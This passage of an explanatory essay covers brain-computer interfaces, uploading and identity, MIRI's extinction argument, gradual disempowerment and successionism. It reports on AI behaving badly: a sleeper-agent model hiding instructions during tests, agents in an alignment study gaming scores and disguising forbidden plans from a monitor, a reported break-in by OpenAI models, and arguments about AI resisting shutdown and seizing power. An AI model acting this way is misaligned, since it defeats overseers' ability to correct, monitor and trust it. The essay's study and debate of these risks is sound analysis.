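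The implants help some patients. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that a participant named Nick controlled his cursor at more than 10 bits per second within a week and used the system to feed himself with a robotic arm. At the University of California, Davis, an implant has let a man with ALS, a disease that gradually destroys muscle control, speak with 99% accuracy. He used it independently every day for two years and works full time, according to Constantin's *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (2026). Another implant decodes attempted finger movements on a keyboard. One participant used it to type 22 words per minute and got 1.6% of them wrong, according to Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026).

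Merge Labs, named after the idea, is at a much earlier stage. Altman co-founded it, and OpenAI, which he runs, is an investor. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* puts its first funding round at $252 million. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) describes the company's mission as "bridging biological and artificial intelligence". The company hopes to use molecules and ultrasound instead of implanted wires, and expects moving from research to products to take decades, according to Hypebeast's *OpenAI Leads $252 Million USD Bet*.

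Some people expect it much sooner. In *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, Naomi Bashkansky (2026) predicts that within a couple of years people will talk to their AIs mainly by thinking, while wearing a headband. Bashkansky's new employer, Conduit, is training models on brain activity recorded from outside the skull.

### Ten bits per second

Musk argues for Neuralink on the grounds that people have much more to tell a computer than their fingers can convey. Zheng and Meister tested that assumption by estimating how much information people produce or take in during many kinds of task.

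A bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so picking one of 1,024 equally likely squares on a screen takes 10 bits. English text carries much less per letter than the size of the alphabet suggests, because readers can often guess what comes next. It averages about one bit per character. A very good typist produces 120 words a minute:

2 words per second × 5 characters × 1 bit = 10 bits per second

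The same calculation gives a rate for any device that produces English text. The table uses it for every row with a speed in words per minute.

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Typing with the implant that Brown University describes (22 words per minute) | 1.8 |
| Neuralink's reported text speed (40 words per minute) | 3.3 |
| An earlier speech implant (62 words per minute) | 5.2 |
| Using a computer mouse | 8–10 |
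| Neuralink's fastest cursor control | over 10 |
| Expert typing (120 words per minute) | 10 |
| Neuralink's goal for text (140 words per minute) | 11.7 |
| Speaking at a comfortable pace for listeners (160 words per minute) | 13 |
| Ordinary speech, averaged over 17 languages | 39 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |

The cursor figures treat every target as equally likely, so they aren't strictly comparable with the figures for text. The two speech figures differ because the study of 17 languages measured how predictable each syllable is from only the one before it, which makes speech look less predictable than it is.

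An implant can already give a paralysed person about the same control of a cursor as an able-bodied person has with a mouse. That is a huge gain for a patient, but a healthy person would be having brain surgery to get control that a mouse already provides. Even Neuralink's target speed for text is slower than talking.

People are slow even at tasks that need little movement, which counts against a reply believers could make, that the mind is fast and only the hands and mouth are slow. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 43 quintillion possible arrangements, so specifying one takes about 65 bits. One record-holder memorised the scramble in 5.5 seconds, or about 12 bits a second. A memory champion who learned the order of a shuffled pack of cards in under 13 seconds managed about 18 bits a second. Zheng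 and Meister conclude that the limit is in the brain. They suggest that Musk use a telephone instead of an implant, because they predict he would communicate with his computer at about 10 bits a second however good the implant was.

If they are right, a perfect interface would not help people keep up with AI for long. Suppose it let everyone communicate at 40 bits a second, four times as fast as an expert typist. An AI that writes 75 words a second, which is not unusual today, already produces about 375 bits a second by the same measure, and its owner can run thousands of copies.

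"About 10" is a loose figure, since the measurements run from about 5 to 50, but a factor of five matters little in a comparison with machines. A more serious gap in the argument is that all the measurements come from behaviour. In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) also doubts that more electrodes will greatly speed up communication, but leaves open whether the brain contains a faster stream of plans or meanings, so far unmeasured, that never shows in behaviour.

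Matt Angle, in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, accepts the low estimates of how fast people think, even though his company, Paradromics, makes implants. He says the best candidate for replacement may be "our thinking". He still wants high-capacity devices, and compares them to a camera, which needs many pixels to read the few characters on a number plate. Paradromics reports over 200 bits a second in its own benchmark, but that measures what the device can carry, and nobody has shown that a person can make choices that fast. Angle also argues that experience is much richer than decisions. Choosing which of two hoops to throw a basketball through is a one-bit decision, but the player would not enjoy the game much if a robot took the shot. That is a good reason to restore a blind person's sight or a paralysed person's movement, but it does little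 to support Musk's aim of keeping pace with AI.

Zheng and Meister's argument applies less to Kurzweil's plan, because he wants to add thinking capacity as well as faster output from the brain. Information also moves within the brain at far more than 10 bits a second. About 200 million nerve fibres join its two halves, and by Zheng and Meister's estimate a single neuron in the cortex transmits about 10 bits a second, so together the fibres could carry around two billion bits a second. Extra layers in the cloud would presumably need a connection on roughly that scale to feel like part of the same mind, whereas Neuralink's implant has about a thousand electrodes.

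Adding many more threads is difficult because each one pushes brain tissue aside. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) describes a possible alternative. Surgeons would place lab-grown neurons on the surface of the brain, and the neurons would grow into it and form connections. A camera or electrodes would read the new neurons, and light would send signals back through them. The patent, issued in November 2026, protects the idea but does not show that it works in people.

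Putting knowledge into a brain may be harder than getting messages out. Believers like to imagine downloading the skills of a karate black belt. Jiang points out that a skill like playing the piano depends on the player's own hands, hearing and habits of correcting mistakes, so one pianist's brain activity would not fit another's body. Stimulating the brain might speed up practice but would not replace it. Jiang leaves open whether purely factual knowledge would be easier.

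### Would you survive it?

The philosopher Susan Schneider thinks a person might not survive merging with AI, even if all the engineering works. She worries that microchips might not support consciousness, in which case replacing enough of the brain would leave something that acts like you but feels nothing, which philosophers call a zombie. She argues that radical enhancement is dangerous even if chips can be conscious, because after too many changes "the person who remains may not even be you" (quoted in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?*, 2026).

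Schneider set out the full argument in her 2019 book *Artificial You*. It depends on what makes someone the same person over time. If you are a particular living brain, an upload is somebody else. Kurzweil and many other believers think a person is a pattern of information, which could move from neurons to silicon as a song can move from a record to a computer file.

Schneider replies that even if you are the pattern, merging might not preserve you. Merging is supposed to change the pattern enormously, by adding memories, senses and speed and perhaps deleting old habits of thought. A large enough change would end you, so believers have to explain how much change a person can survive.

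Copying causes another problem. Suppose a clinic scans a dying man without harming him and starts up the upload in the next room. The upload has the right pattern and remembers walking into the clinic, but the man is still in his chair, still dying. There are now two people, so having the right pattern can't be enough to make the upload *him*. Destroying the brain during the scan would leave only the upload, but it's hard to see how killing the man would turn the upload into him.

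Moravec's surgery is meant to avoid this, because the patient never stops thinking and there is never a second person. In his 2010 article on the singularity, Chalmers describes a slower version in which doctors replace 1% of a brain each month for 100 months. Losing 1% of your neurons to a working substitute surely doesn't kill you, and it is hard to identify a later month in which you would die. Chalmers considers gradual replacement the safest way to upload.

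It is a strong reply, but small changes can add up to a big one even if nobody can say where the line falls. The surgeon could also run the finished program on two computers, and the problem of the dying man would return. Moravec's button doesn't settle the matter either, because the program reproduces all the signals the old tissue would have sent, including those that lead to speech. The patient would report no difference even if some experience had disappeared. Chalmers finds such a loss implausible, because the patient would then be thinking clearly while being badly wrong about their own experience.

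More importantly, Moravec's surgeon tries to keep the mind working as before, so the example doesn't answer Schneider's worry that merging would change it a great deal. The theory of psychological continuity, which goes back to John Locke, offers a better reply. It holds that overlapping links of memory, character and intention make you the same person you were years ago. A fifty-year-old may share almost no memories or opinions with the five-year-old they once were, yet nobody thinks the child died. On this view, a person can survive enormous change if it comes slowly enough. But becoming a million times more intelligent within a few years would strain those links much more than growing up does.

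The philosopher Derek Parfit went further and argued that identity is not what matters. In his view, if someone in the future is continuous with you in the right way, that is about as good as ordinary survival, even if there are two of them. The position is consistent and would make non-destructive uploading worthwhile, though the person whose brain was copied might find it hard to accept.

No experiment could easily decide between these views, because an upload with your memories would say it was you whether or not it was right. How much this doubt should matter depends on why someone wants to merge. A person with a week to live risks little by trying a procedure with a 10% chance of survival, but a healthy forty-year-old who undergoes it to stay competitive risks perhaps forty more years of life. Today's implants don't raise the problem, since nobody doubts that Arbaugh was still the same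 person after he learned to move a cursor with his mind.

An upload that did preserve the person would still need a computer to run on. Émile Torres, a philosopher and prominent critic of the movement, asks who would own that computer. Torres is sure that billionaires would keep everyone else out. That is speculation, but ownership would matter, because whoever controlled the hardware could copy, alter or switch off the people on it. Torres also expects uploads to share memories so freely that they would merge into a single hive mind. Uploads might choose not to, but if they did merge, it would be hard to say which individuals had escaped death.

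### The slow part of the system

A separate objection to merging as a way to keep up with AI is that the human would become the slowest part of the combined system, which would give the system's owner a reason to remove the person. Suppose a job takes an hour, with the AI working for 50 minutes and a person spending 10 giving directions and checking. If the AI becomes fifty times faster, the job takes 11 minutes, and the person accounts for 10 of them. A better interface might halve the person's time and cut the job to 6 minutes, but removing the person would cut it to 1.

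Something like this has already happened in chess, where Vinge had suggested tournaments for human-computer teams. For some years a good player with a computer could beat a computer alone. Chess programs then improved so much that a human partner now adds little or nothing. But chess has a fixed goal, and in most work someone still has to decide what is worth doing.

Bashkansky imagines a morning in 2027 that shows how users might lose even those decisions. The wearer of a headband looks at some plots and feels vaguely confused by the labels. Conduit's model predicts what the wearer would have said and automatically sends it to an AI agent, which starts working. Later, while the wearer makes coffee, a passing thought about the next day's lunch leads the agent to update another plot. Bashkansky wants AI to feel like an extension of the user, and this might well feel like one, even though the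 wearer gave only a hint and the software determined the instruction.

Jiang points out that a word can be active in the brain as one of several candidates, and that a person can prepare an action and then cancel it. A decoded signal therefore becomes something the person has *said* only when they recognise and approve it. Waiting for that approval limits a system to human speed, and skipping it makes the system faster by letting the machine make more of the choices.

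Zheng and Meister expect people to eventually avoid places built for machines that think at thousands of bits a second, as snails should avoid highways. Altman's essay presented merging as the way to escape a similar fate, in which humans are only "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over control. If the human contribution to a merged system keeps shrinking, humans could still end up handing over control, but more gradually.

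Slow people can direct faster ones. The owner of a company makes few of its decisions, and 10 bits a second is plenty for approving or rejecting a plan. But this works only if the staff explain the plan honestly and do as the owner says. An AI that did the same would be aligned, and its owner could instruct it through a keyboard. If the AI had other aims, connecting it directly to the owner's brain would add to the danger.

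Kurzweil would reply that the layers in the cloud would be as much a part of the person as the layers in the skull. On that view, the person still exists when the artificial part does most of the thinking, and even after the biological part dies. His reply holds only if the person survives so large a change, which Schneider doubts.

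## Why do other believers expect human extinction?

Many believers expect that a superintelligence will not do what people want, and people cannot direct an AI much faster than themselves unless it does. Yudkowsky, who once wanted the singularity to come as fast as possible, now makes the best-known case for this view with Nate Soares, the president of MIRI. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that building superhuman AI on our current path will cause human extinction. They expect humanity to lose a conflict with such an AI as easily as the best chess players lose to modern programs.

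MIRI's *The Problem*, an online introduction to the same argument, puts the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field, has estimated the chance at 10% within twenty years on one occasion and at more than 50% on another. Believers call such an estimate a P(doom).

### The argument

1. A mind can be very intelligent and have almost any goal. A con artist may understand exactly what honesty requires and have no wish to be honest. The usual name for this claim is the orthogonality thesis.
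2. Many different goals give a reason to gain resources and avoid being switched off. Drivers with different destinations all stop for fuel. If an AI's goal is to move a ball up a hill, a person who reaches for the off switch is an obstacle, just as a wall would be. The technical term is instrumental convergence.
3. Training does not reliably produce the goals its designers want. Natural selection in effect trained humans to pass on their genes, but it gave them a taste for sweet and fatty food, which stopped being a good guide to nutrition once people invented junk food.
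4. People could not correct a system far more capable than they are. Engineers can retrain a chatbot that insults its users because the chatbot can't stop them. A superintelligence with the wrong goal would have a reason to stop them, since a new goal would get in the way of the old one, and it would probably be able to.
5. The default result is therefore extinction. Builders who clear a wood for a motorway have nothing against the beetles that live there. An AI that used the Earth's land and energy for its own purposes could kill everyone with as little malice.

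The example of the drivers comes from *Instrumental Convergence*, a page on the companion website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The examples of the ball and the junk food come from MIRI.

In this argument, a system has a goal if it keeps steering towards an outcome despite obstacles, as the chess program Stockfish does when an opponent upsets its plans. It doesn't have to desire or feel anything. MIRI expects superintelligence to have goals in this sense because long, complicated tasks require that kind of persistence. It thinks ChatGPT seemed to lack goals for the same reason that ChatGPT was bad at long projects. AI agents have since become much better at long projects, which is consistent with this view. But an agent that works on a program for a day and then stops has been persistent only about that program, and the argument depends on goals that outlast any one job. AI Impacts,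 in its outline of the argument, suggests that training may produce goal-directed systems by accident, and that people will have commercial reasons to build them anyway.

Whether an AI would seize power also depends on how much it could gain. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2024), a review of arguments for catastrophic risk, describes the case for dangerous power-seeking as holding "under certain assumptions". Suppose an AI can either cooperate with people and reach its goal 99% of the time, or try to seize control and lose everything if it fails. If its goal is to book a flight, seizing control makes sense only if the attempt has a more than 99% chance of success. If its goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and control would let it make a million times as many, a chance of about one in a million is enough.

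Yudkowsky and Soares assume that a superintelligence would have many strange preferences, some of them open-ended like the paperclips. One open-ended preference would be enough to give it a reason to take control. Even an AI with a limited goal, like the flight-booker, might do slightly better by taking control if it were powerful enough to be almost sure of winning. Limited goals would therefore restrain a moderately capable AI much better than a superintelligence.

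Developers have to choose a goal that stays safe when a very capable system pursues it to the limit, and they also have to get the system to adopt that goal. MIRI considers the second problem, which researchers call inner alignment, more basic. Developers build a modern AI by choosing a learning method that adjusts the model until its behaviour scores well. They don't write its goals in code, so they can't be sure what it has learned to pursue. Cold Takes' *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity?* points out that when people do the scoring, confused or misinformed judges will sometimes penalise an accurate answer and reward a deceptive one.

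The comparison with evolution has two weaknesses. MIRI concedes that today's training methods are much less random than natural selection. Developers can also test a model and retrain it, whereas natural selection had no such way to find and correct the human taste for sugar. MIRI replies that tests show how a model behaves but may not reveal its goals. Giving someone power in a board game while they know you are watching, for example, doesn't show whether they would abuse real power. In Anthropic's 2024 "Sleeper Agents" experiment, which MIRI cites, a model hid secret instructions during evaluations and worked out, rather badly, when to lie. So a model can hide a goal from its testers, although the researchers had given this model the goal it hid.

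The LessWrong version of *The problem* (2025) argues that most possible goals for a superintelligence would be very bad for people, so it is a fallacy to give good and bad outcomes even odds just because nobody knows which goals it would have. In the same way, a lottery ticket doesn't have an even chance of winning just because nobody knows which number will be drawn. But developers try to shape a model's goals by training it on human writing and rewarding it for being helpful, so the odds depend on how well that training works.

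### How much depends on a fast takeoff?

The claims that intelligence can serve any goal and that most goals favour gaining resources do not depend on how quickly AI develops. The claim about training partly does, since developers who spend years with slightly weaker systems have more chances to find out what goes wrong. The claim that people could not correct a superintelligence depends on speed the most.

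MIRI stresses that people must solve many alignment problems on the "first critical try". Engineers normally get AI to work by letting it fail, finding out why and trying again, which is impossible if the failure kills everyone. Even in a slow takeoff, some system would be the first able to overpower humanity if it tried, but it would closely resemble the one before it, which people had been able to study and correct. If AI instead improved a thousandfold within months, the lessons of the previous system might be useless.

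One reader in the LessWrong discussion of *The Problem* thought that three years of working with nearly human-level AI would make a takeover look "3x less likely". That would reduce MIRI's figure from 90% to 30%. Another commenter doubts that anyone can model those years with much confidence. That doubt is probably right, but it also makes 90% hard to justify.

A figure that high requires every step to be nearly certain. If each of the five steps had a 98% chance of holding, given the ones before, the chance of all five would be only about 90%. This calculation is a little unfair to MIRI, since AI might also kill everyone by a route that skips a step. Still, someone who gives two of the steps a 70% chance and is sure of the rest gets 49%, which is still very alarming but a very different forecast.

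### What the reviewers said

Several reviewers thought *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* claimed more than it proved. Lawfare calls its central thesis "unproven" because it depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would defeat humanity, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman system. A reviewer on the Effective Altruism Forum had hoped to learn in detail how modern AI works and why current safety methods are likely to fail, but found a "completely abstract argument."

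MIRI was deliberately blunt because it thinks the public is tired of careful messages and might act on a clear one, according to Scott Alexander's *Book Review* on Astral Codex Ten. He contrasts MIRI with "incrementalists", who think a moderate tone keeps them on good terms with universities, companies and governments. Alexander's own short version of the argument, quoted in I'd Rather Be Writing's *Book review*, is that AI may become smarter than humans, and that since humans used their intelligence to replace chimps, "maybe AI will eventually replace us". That is a good reason to worry, but the book's title makes a more certain claim.

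The comparison with chess makes victory for the AI look easier than it might be. Chess players start with the same pieces, and a good player who starts a queen ahead can beat a program that would win an even game. Humans start with the factories, the power stations and the armies. The value of that lead depends on how long people keep it, and companies are already giving AI systems access to their money, code and laboratories.

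Some people hope that several superintelligences would keep one another in check. Yudkowsky and Soares reply on their book's companion site that the superintelligences could agree to divide the available resources, and would then want to stop anyone from creating others that would need a share. This reply depends on the claim that training would fail to make any of them care about people, because even one that did might be a powerful ally for humanity.

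In his critique "How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?", the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that an AI might have quite alien goals and still refuse to seize power, much as an accountant can dislike everything a firm stands for without stealing from it. Developers would then need to instill only a reliable refusal, rather than the whole of human values. But Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that training can reliably instill even a motivation of that kind.

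80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists another critique alongside Carlsmith's, "Unfalsifiable stories of doom" by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. The charge of unfalsifiability has some force. If a model misbehaves, believers in extinction can cite it as a warning, and if it behaves well, they can say that it is docile only while docility is convenient. But MIRI does predict that deception will become more serious as AI becomes more capable. If stronger models deceived people less, even when researchers could look inside them and check, MIRI ought to lower its estimate of the risk.

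### Evidence from today's models

Experiments can test part of the claim about training. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (giving in to a user who is wrong). For each kind, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, propose a training method, train the small model for about half an hour and receive a score based on three to five tests.

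The score measured how much of the gap to a perfect result the method had closed, so a model that rose from 60% to 80% on a test had closed half of it. Chen and colleagues combined the test results with a geometric mean, which falls to zero if any test shows no improvement, so an agent could not succeed by improving one result and neglecting the others. They also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

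The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures. The methods also worked on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues compared these methods with ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who covered seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the humans had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while each of the agents' winning scores was the best of roughly 150.

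In another experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model (158 versus 156 on an index of AI capability). After about 60 hours, the unfinished model scored 65% on an audit of its behaviour. The released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The result is encouraging for those who hope that each generation of AI will help align the next. But in a fast takeoff, the model creating the training data might be far weaker than the one being trained.

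The same study gives Yudkowsky and Soares some support. Of the 1,601 methods the agents proposed, 39 (2.4%) involved cheating. Most of the cheating agents resubmitted the same model to get a higher score by chance. Some built training data that imitated the tests, and others disguised forbidden plans so that a monitor would approve them. These agents pursued the score when the researchers wanted better methods, which is a small, harmless case of an AI learning the wrong goal. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating, but they note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. The OpenAI models' break-in to Hugging Face's systems was much more serious.

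These results are good evidence that training can improve an AI's behaviour. But they can't show whether a well-behaved model has good goals or has merely learned what its examiners look for, and a superintelligence could pass the tests either way. The agents also need a test to work against, so they can't fix a failure that nobody has thought to measure. Chen and colleagues add that some failures may appear only during days of independent work, which would make each experiment slow. They worry that alignment would then keep improving, but more slowly than capability. How dangerous that is depends, again, on the speed of the takeoff.

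### Losing control gradually

Humanity could also lose control without a takeover, even if no AI has the wrong goals. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well mostly because they can't run without human participation. In the United States, about 60% of GDP pays for labour, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd.

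If AI can do all this work better or more cheaply, people lose the influence that came with being needed, even if every AI does exactly what its owner asks. Suppose a company replaces its staff with AI because its competitors have done so. The former workers have less to spend, so what they want matters less to businesses. The government gets more of its revenue from taxes on AI companies, so, like some oil states, it depends less on its citizens and can neglect them. The companies spend part of their profits on lobbying for looser rules, and automated police make protest ineffective.

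The same could happen to culture. Kulveit and colleagues note that harmful ideologies have always been limited, because a belief that destroyed its followers had nobody left to spread it. AI systems that write, recommend and discuss ideas could keep such a belief going without human followers.

In the milder outcome, people stay comfortable, perhaps on public payments, but no longer decide where society is going. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until they can't afford necessities, which could end in extinction. Taxing AI profits and sharing out the money would help for a time, but it would leave people dependent on a state that no longer needed them.

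On the companion site, Yudkowsky and Soares dismiss the worry that AI will persuade humanity to stop having children and die out over a century. They argue that an AI would prefer a faster plan, because it would leave less time for something to go wrong. That is a fair reply to anyone who imagines an AI plotting a slow extinction, but not to Kulveit and colleagues, whose argument doesn't require anyone to plan the outcome.

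A better objection is that people would fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that gradual accounts include only feedback that makes matters worse, and show a society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition. People also act on what they expect. Customers who fear that a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money, and fear of AI could likewise cause an upheaval, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity", before the technology itself does.

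This makes a smooth decline less likely, but an upheaval could also turn out badly, for example if it frightened a government into automating its police sooner. Kulveit and colleagues expect those who resist by refusing to hand work over to AI to lose out to competitors who do hand it over. A rule that bound all competitors could prevent this. Such rules are common within a country but much harder to enforce between rival countries.

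### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the idea of a sudden leap, which the most frightening scenarios depend on. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet and expect it to transform society over decades. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson treats their question of whether AI is normal as the fundamental one.

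Their case rests largely on the delay between inventing a technology and using it well. For nearly forty years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, electricity hardly affected productivity figures, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers to benefit from it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

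Narayanan and Kapoor also separate what an AI can do from the power it has. They think people can let AI become more capable while limiting its access, monitoring it, and adding mechanisms that automatically stop it when something goes wrong. They doubt that AI will far outperform people at most real work. As a test, they predict that it won't do meaningfully better than trained humans at forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are right about persuasion, it would be much harder for an AI to persuade people to release it from confinement.

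Narayanan and Kapoor answer the paperclip story with a simpler one. Someone tells a robot to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible, and it ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips. Its owner switches it off and has it redesigned, long before anyone would trust it with something important. This is a good answer to the worry about an AI that takes orders too literally, but a poor one to the worry about an AI that behaves well until it has enough power, because that AI would pass the early tests. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem that developers can tackle by examining a model's internals and using other AI systems to catch it. MIRI points out that even the researchers who examine models' internals say they don't understand how the models work.

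Kokotajlo and Lifland's organisation, the AI Futures Project, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the boldest users set the pace of adoption. Hospitals have been slow to install official AI systems, but 76% of doctors in one study already used ChatGPT in clinical decisions. The users who matter most for a takeoff are the AI companies, which face little regulation and adopt their own models at once. Narayanan and Kapoor had also argued that the usual concept of superintelligence is incoherent, partly because intelligence has no single scale. The AI Futures Project answered that size has no single scale either, yet a jumbo jet is clearly larger than a person.

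Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their newsletter in September 2025 that self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, because the main obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie outside the AI, and improving its design can't remove them. They also thought the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, but METR's later estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research makes that claim look much less certain. *AI is not normal technology*, a post on LessWrong, also argues that even if AI's effects are gradual at first, this doesn't show that it will keep behaving like earlier technologies.

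Narayanan and Kapoor make the stronger case about hospitals, factories and offices. They are less convincing about what happens inside AI companies, where few of those delays apply. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, though an army that fears its rivals has perhaps the strongest reason to give machines power before anyone fully trusts them.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative risk", meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could reveal whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements settled the question. Astronomers could take those measurements safely, but if MIRI is right that the worst failures don't appear in weaker systems, settling the question about superintelligence would require building a superintelligence.

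## Why do some believers welcome the replacement of humanity?

Successionism is the view that AI replacing humanity would be acceptable or good, usually because its supporters think whatever came next would be worth more than people are. MIRI, by contrast, fears an AI that kills everyone in pursuit of something worthless. Yudkowsky leaned toward successionism in 2000, before he came to fear AI. The view also overlaps with the hope of merging, because if every human became software, no biological humans would be left, even if nobody had died.

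### Mind children

Hans Moravec, who imagined a robot surgeon moving a patient's mind into a computer, also expected machines to inherit the world. "This is the end," he wrote in 1987, in a passage quoted in *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity* (Wright, 2026). He expected machines to become "something transcending everything we know", and thought people could take pride when the machines called themselves our descendants. His 1988 book calls them "mind children", the offspring of human minds rather than bodies. He thought they would work for us for a while and then seek their own fortunes, while humanity faded away like an aged parent. The surgery was meant for people who preferred to join the machines.

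The comparison with parents makes succession sound gentler than it might be. Parents die of old age whether or not they have children, but humanity has no natural lifespan that is about to run out, so something else would have to cause it to fade away.

Hugo de Garis, who tried to build artificial brains, predicted a war this century over whether to build machines of godlike intelligence, and expected it to kill billions of people. His 2005 book *The Artilect War* calls these machines "artilects", short for "artificial intellects". Cosmists want to build artilects and regard this as humanity's purpose, even if the artilects might exterminate us. Terrans think nothing could justify that risk and would use force to prevent it. De Garis sympathised with the Cosmists. A third group, the Cyborgists, hope to avoid the choice by adding artificial parts to their own brains until they become artilects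 themselves. De Garis thought this would not keep the peace, because Terrans would see little difference between such a person and a machine.

### Sutton and Faggella

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks succession is inevitable. He argued in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that no government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He concludes that the future belongs to AI or to "augmented humans", so he counts merging as one form of succession.

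Sutton also encourages people to feel good about humanity's replacement. In his history of the universe, dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now producing minds that it has designed. People can have children without understanding how intelligence works, but they could understand and change a mind they had designed. Sutton says it is our choice whether to celebrate AIs as our offspring or be horrified by them. In *The future of AI*, a summary of a talk, he recommends "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

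Patel accepted all four steps of the argument but did not find it reassuring. He said that Nazis were human too, and that he would worry about handing power to a generation of them. He suggested teaching AIs to be honest and to refuse harmful requests, the way parents teach children without planning their whole lives. Sutton doubted that there are universal values to teach, but agreed that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people".

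That concession is hard to fit with the rest of his argument. If nobody can stop succession, people who don't want it can't refuse it. The argument also has the same weakness as Vinge's claim that the singularity is inevitable, since the lack of a world government makes an agreement to stop difficult but not impossible.

Daniel Faggella, who founded the AI research firm Emerj, thinks people should aim for a "worthy successor". TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* quotes his definition, which requires the successor to surpass humanity as a whole in "capability, intelligence, ability to survive and (subsequently) moral value". Faggella wants to preserve and expand what he calls "potentia". The writer David Shapiro, who used to hold similar views, can only guess that it means something like "the spark of life". According to Shapiro's *AI is not your tool or slave.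 It is your successor* (2026), the position is that people are morally obliged to create a species better than themselves and then make way for it.

The word "subsequently" in Faggella's definition makes moral value follow from ability. A chess program plays chess far better than a child, but nobody thinks the program has any moral value. The cosmologist Martin Rees adds the missing condition, consciousness, in the title of his episode of Faggella's podcast, "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside" (Faggella, in *Martin Rees*).

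### Musk's bootloader

Elon Musk used to present replacement as bad news. In August 2014 he hoped that humans were "not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", but said this was "unfortunately" looking more likely. He repeated the idea in April 2025 without expressing that hope. On 5 October 2026 he wrote that "propagating super intelligence to the stars" is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

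Gary Marcus called Elon Musk's post "terrifying" and took it to mean that the richest man in the world was ready to replace humans with machines. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller thought Musk had finally revealed his aim. Dean Ball of OpenAI also understood him to mean that people are building a successor species. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reproduces all three reactions. *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (IBTimes UK, 2026) gives a milder reading, in which Musk recast an old warning but was still concerned about safety.

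Comparing humanity to a bootloader doesn't have to mean that AI will destroy it. In Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*, written before the post, Ginevra Davis notes that a computer doesn't necessarily delete its bootloader, which has nothing more to do. She adds that people often play this role for one another, as the immigrants who came to Ellis Island did. But the comparison is imperfect, because most of those immigrants chose to emigrate and their children were human.

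According to Huxiu's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), Musk told his biographer Walter Isaacson in an interview two weeks later that he still thought AI might threaten human survival, and that he doubted people could keep control of something a million times more intelligent. He expected it to treat humans roughly as humans treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, watching from a distance without ruling them. His plan is to make AI curious and truthful, so that it finds human civilisation too interesting to destroy.

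Marcus's reading probably goes too far, because Musk seems to expect humans to survive, though no longer in charge. In 2026, unlike in 2014, Musk calls the bootloader's job a success. The nature reserve is also less reassuring than he suggests, because chimpanzees are endangered and a reserve lasts only as long as people want to keep it.

Many more people in AI accept humanity losing control to AI than accept human extinction. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes an employee of a large AI company who saw no alternative to permanent rule by a benevolent AI, and thought it much better than everyone dying. Critics call this view "handoverism". After living in San Francisco for three weeks, Teslo made a rough guess that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports it. Williams (2026) cites this estimate in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*. Amodei recently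 denied that he or Anthropic supports handover, but Williams thinks his writings suggest otherwise.

### Has evolution always replaced species?

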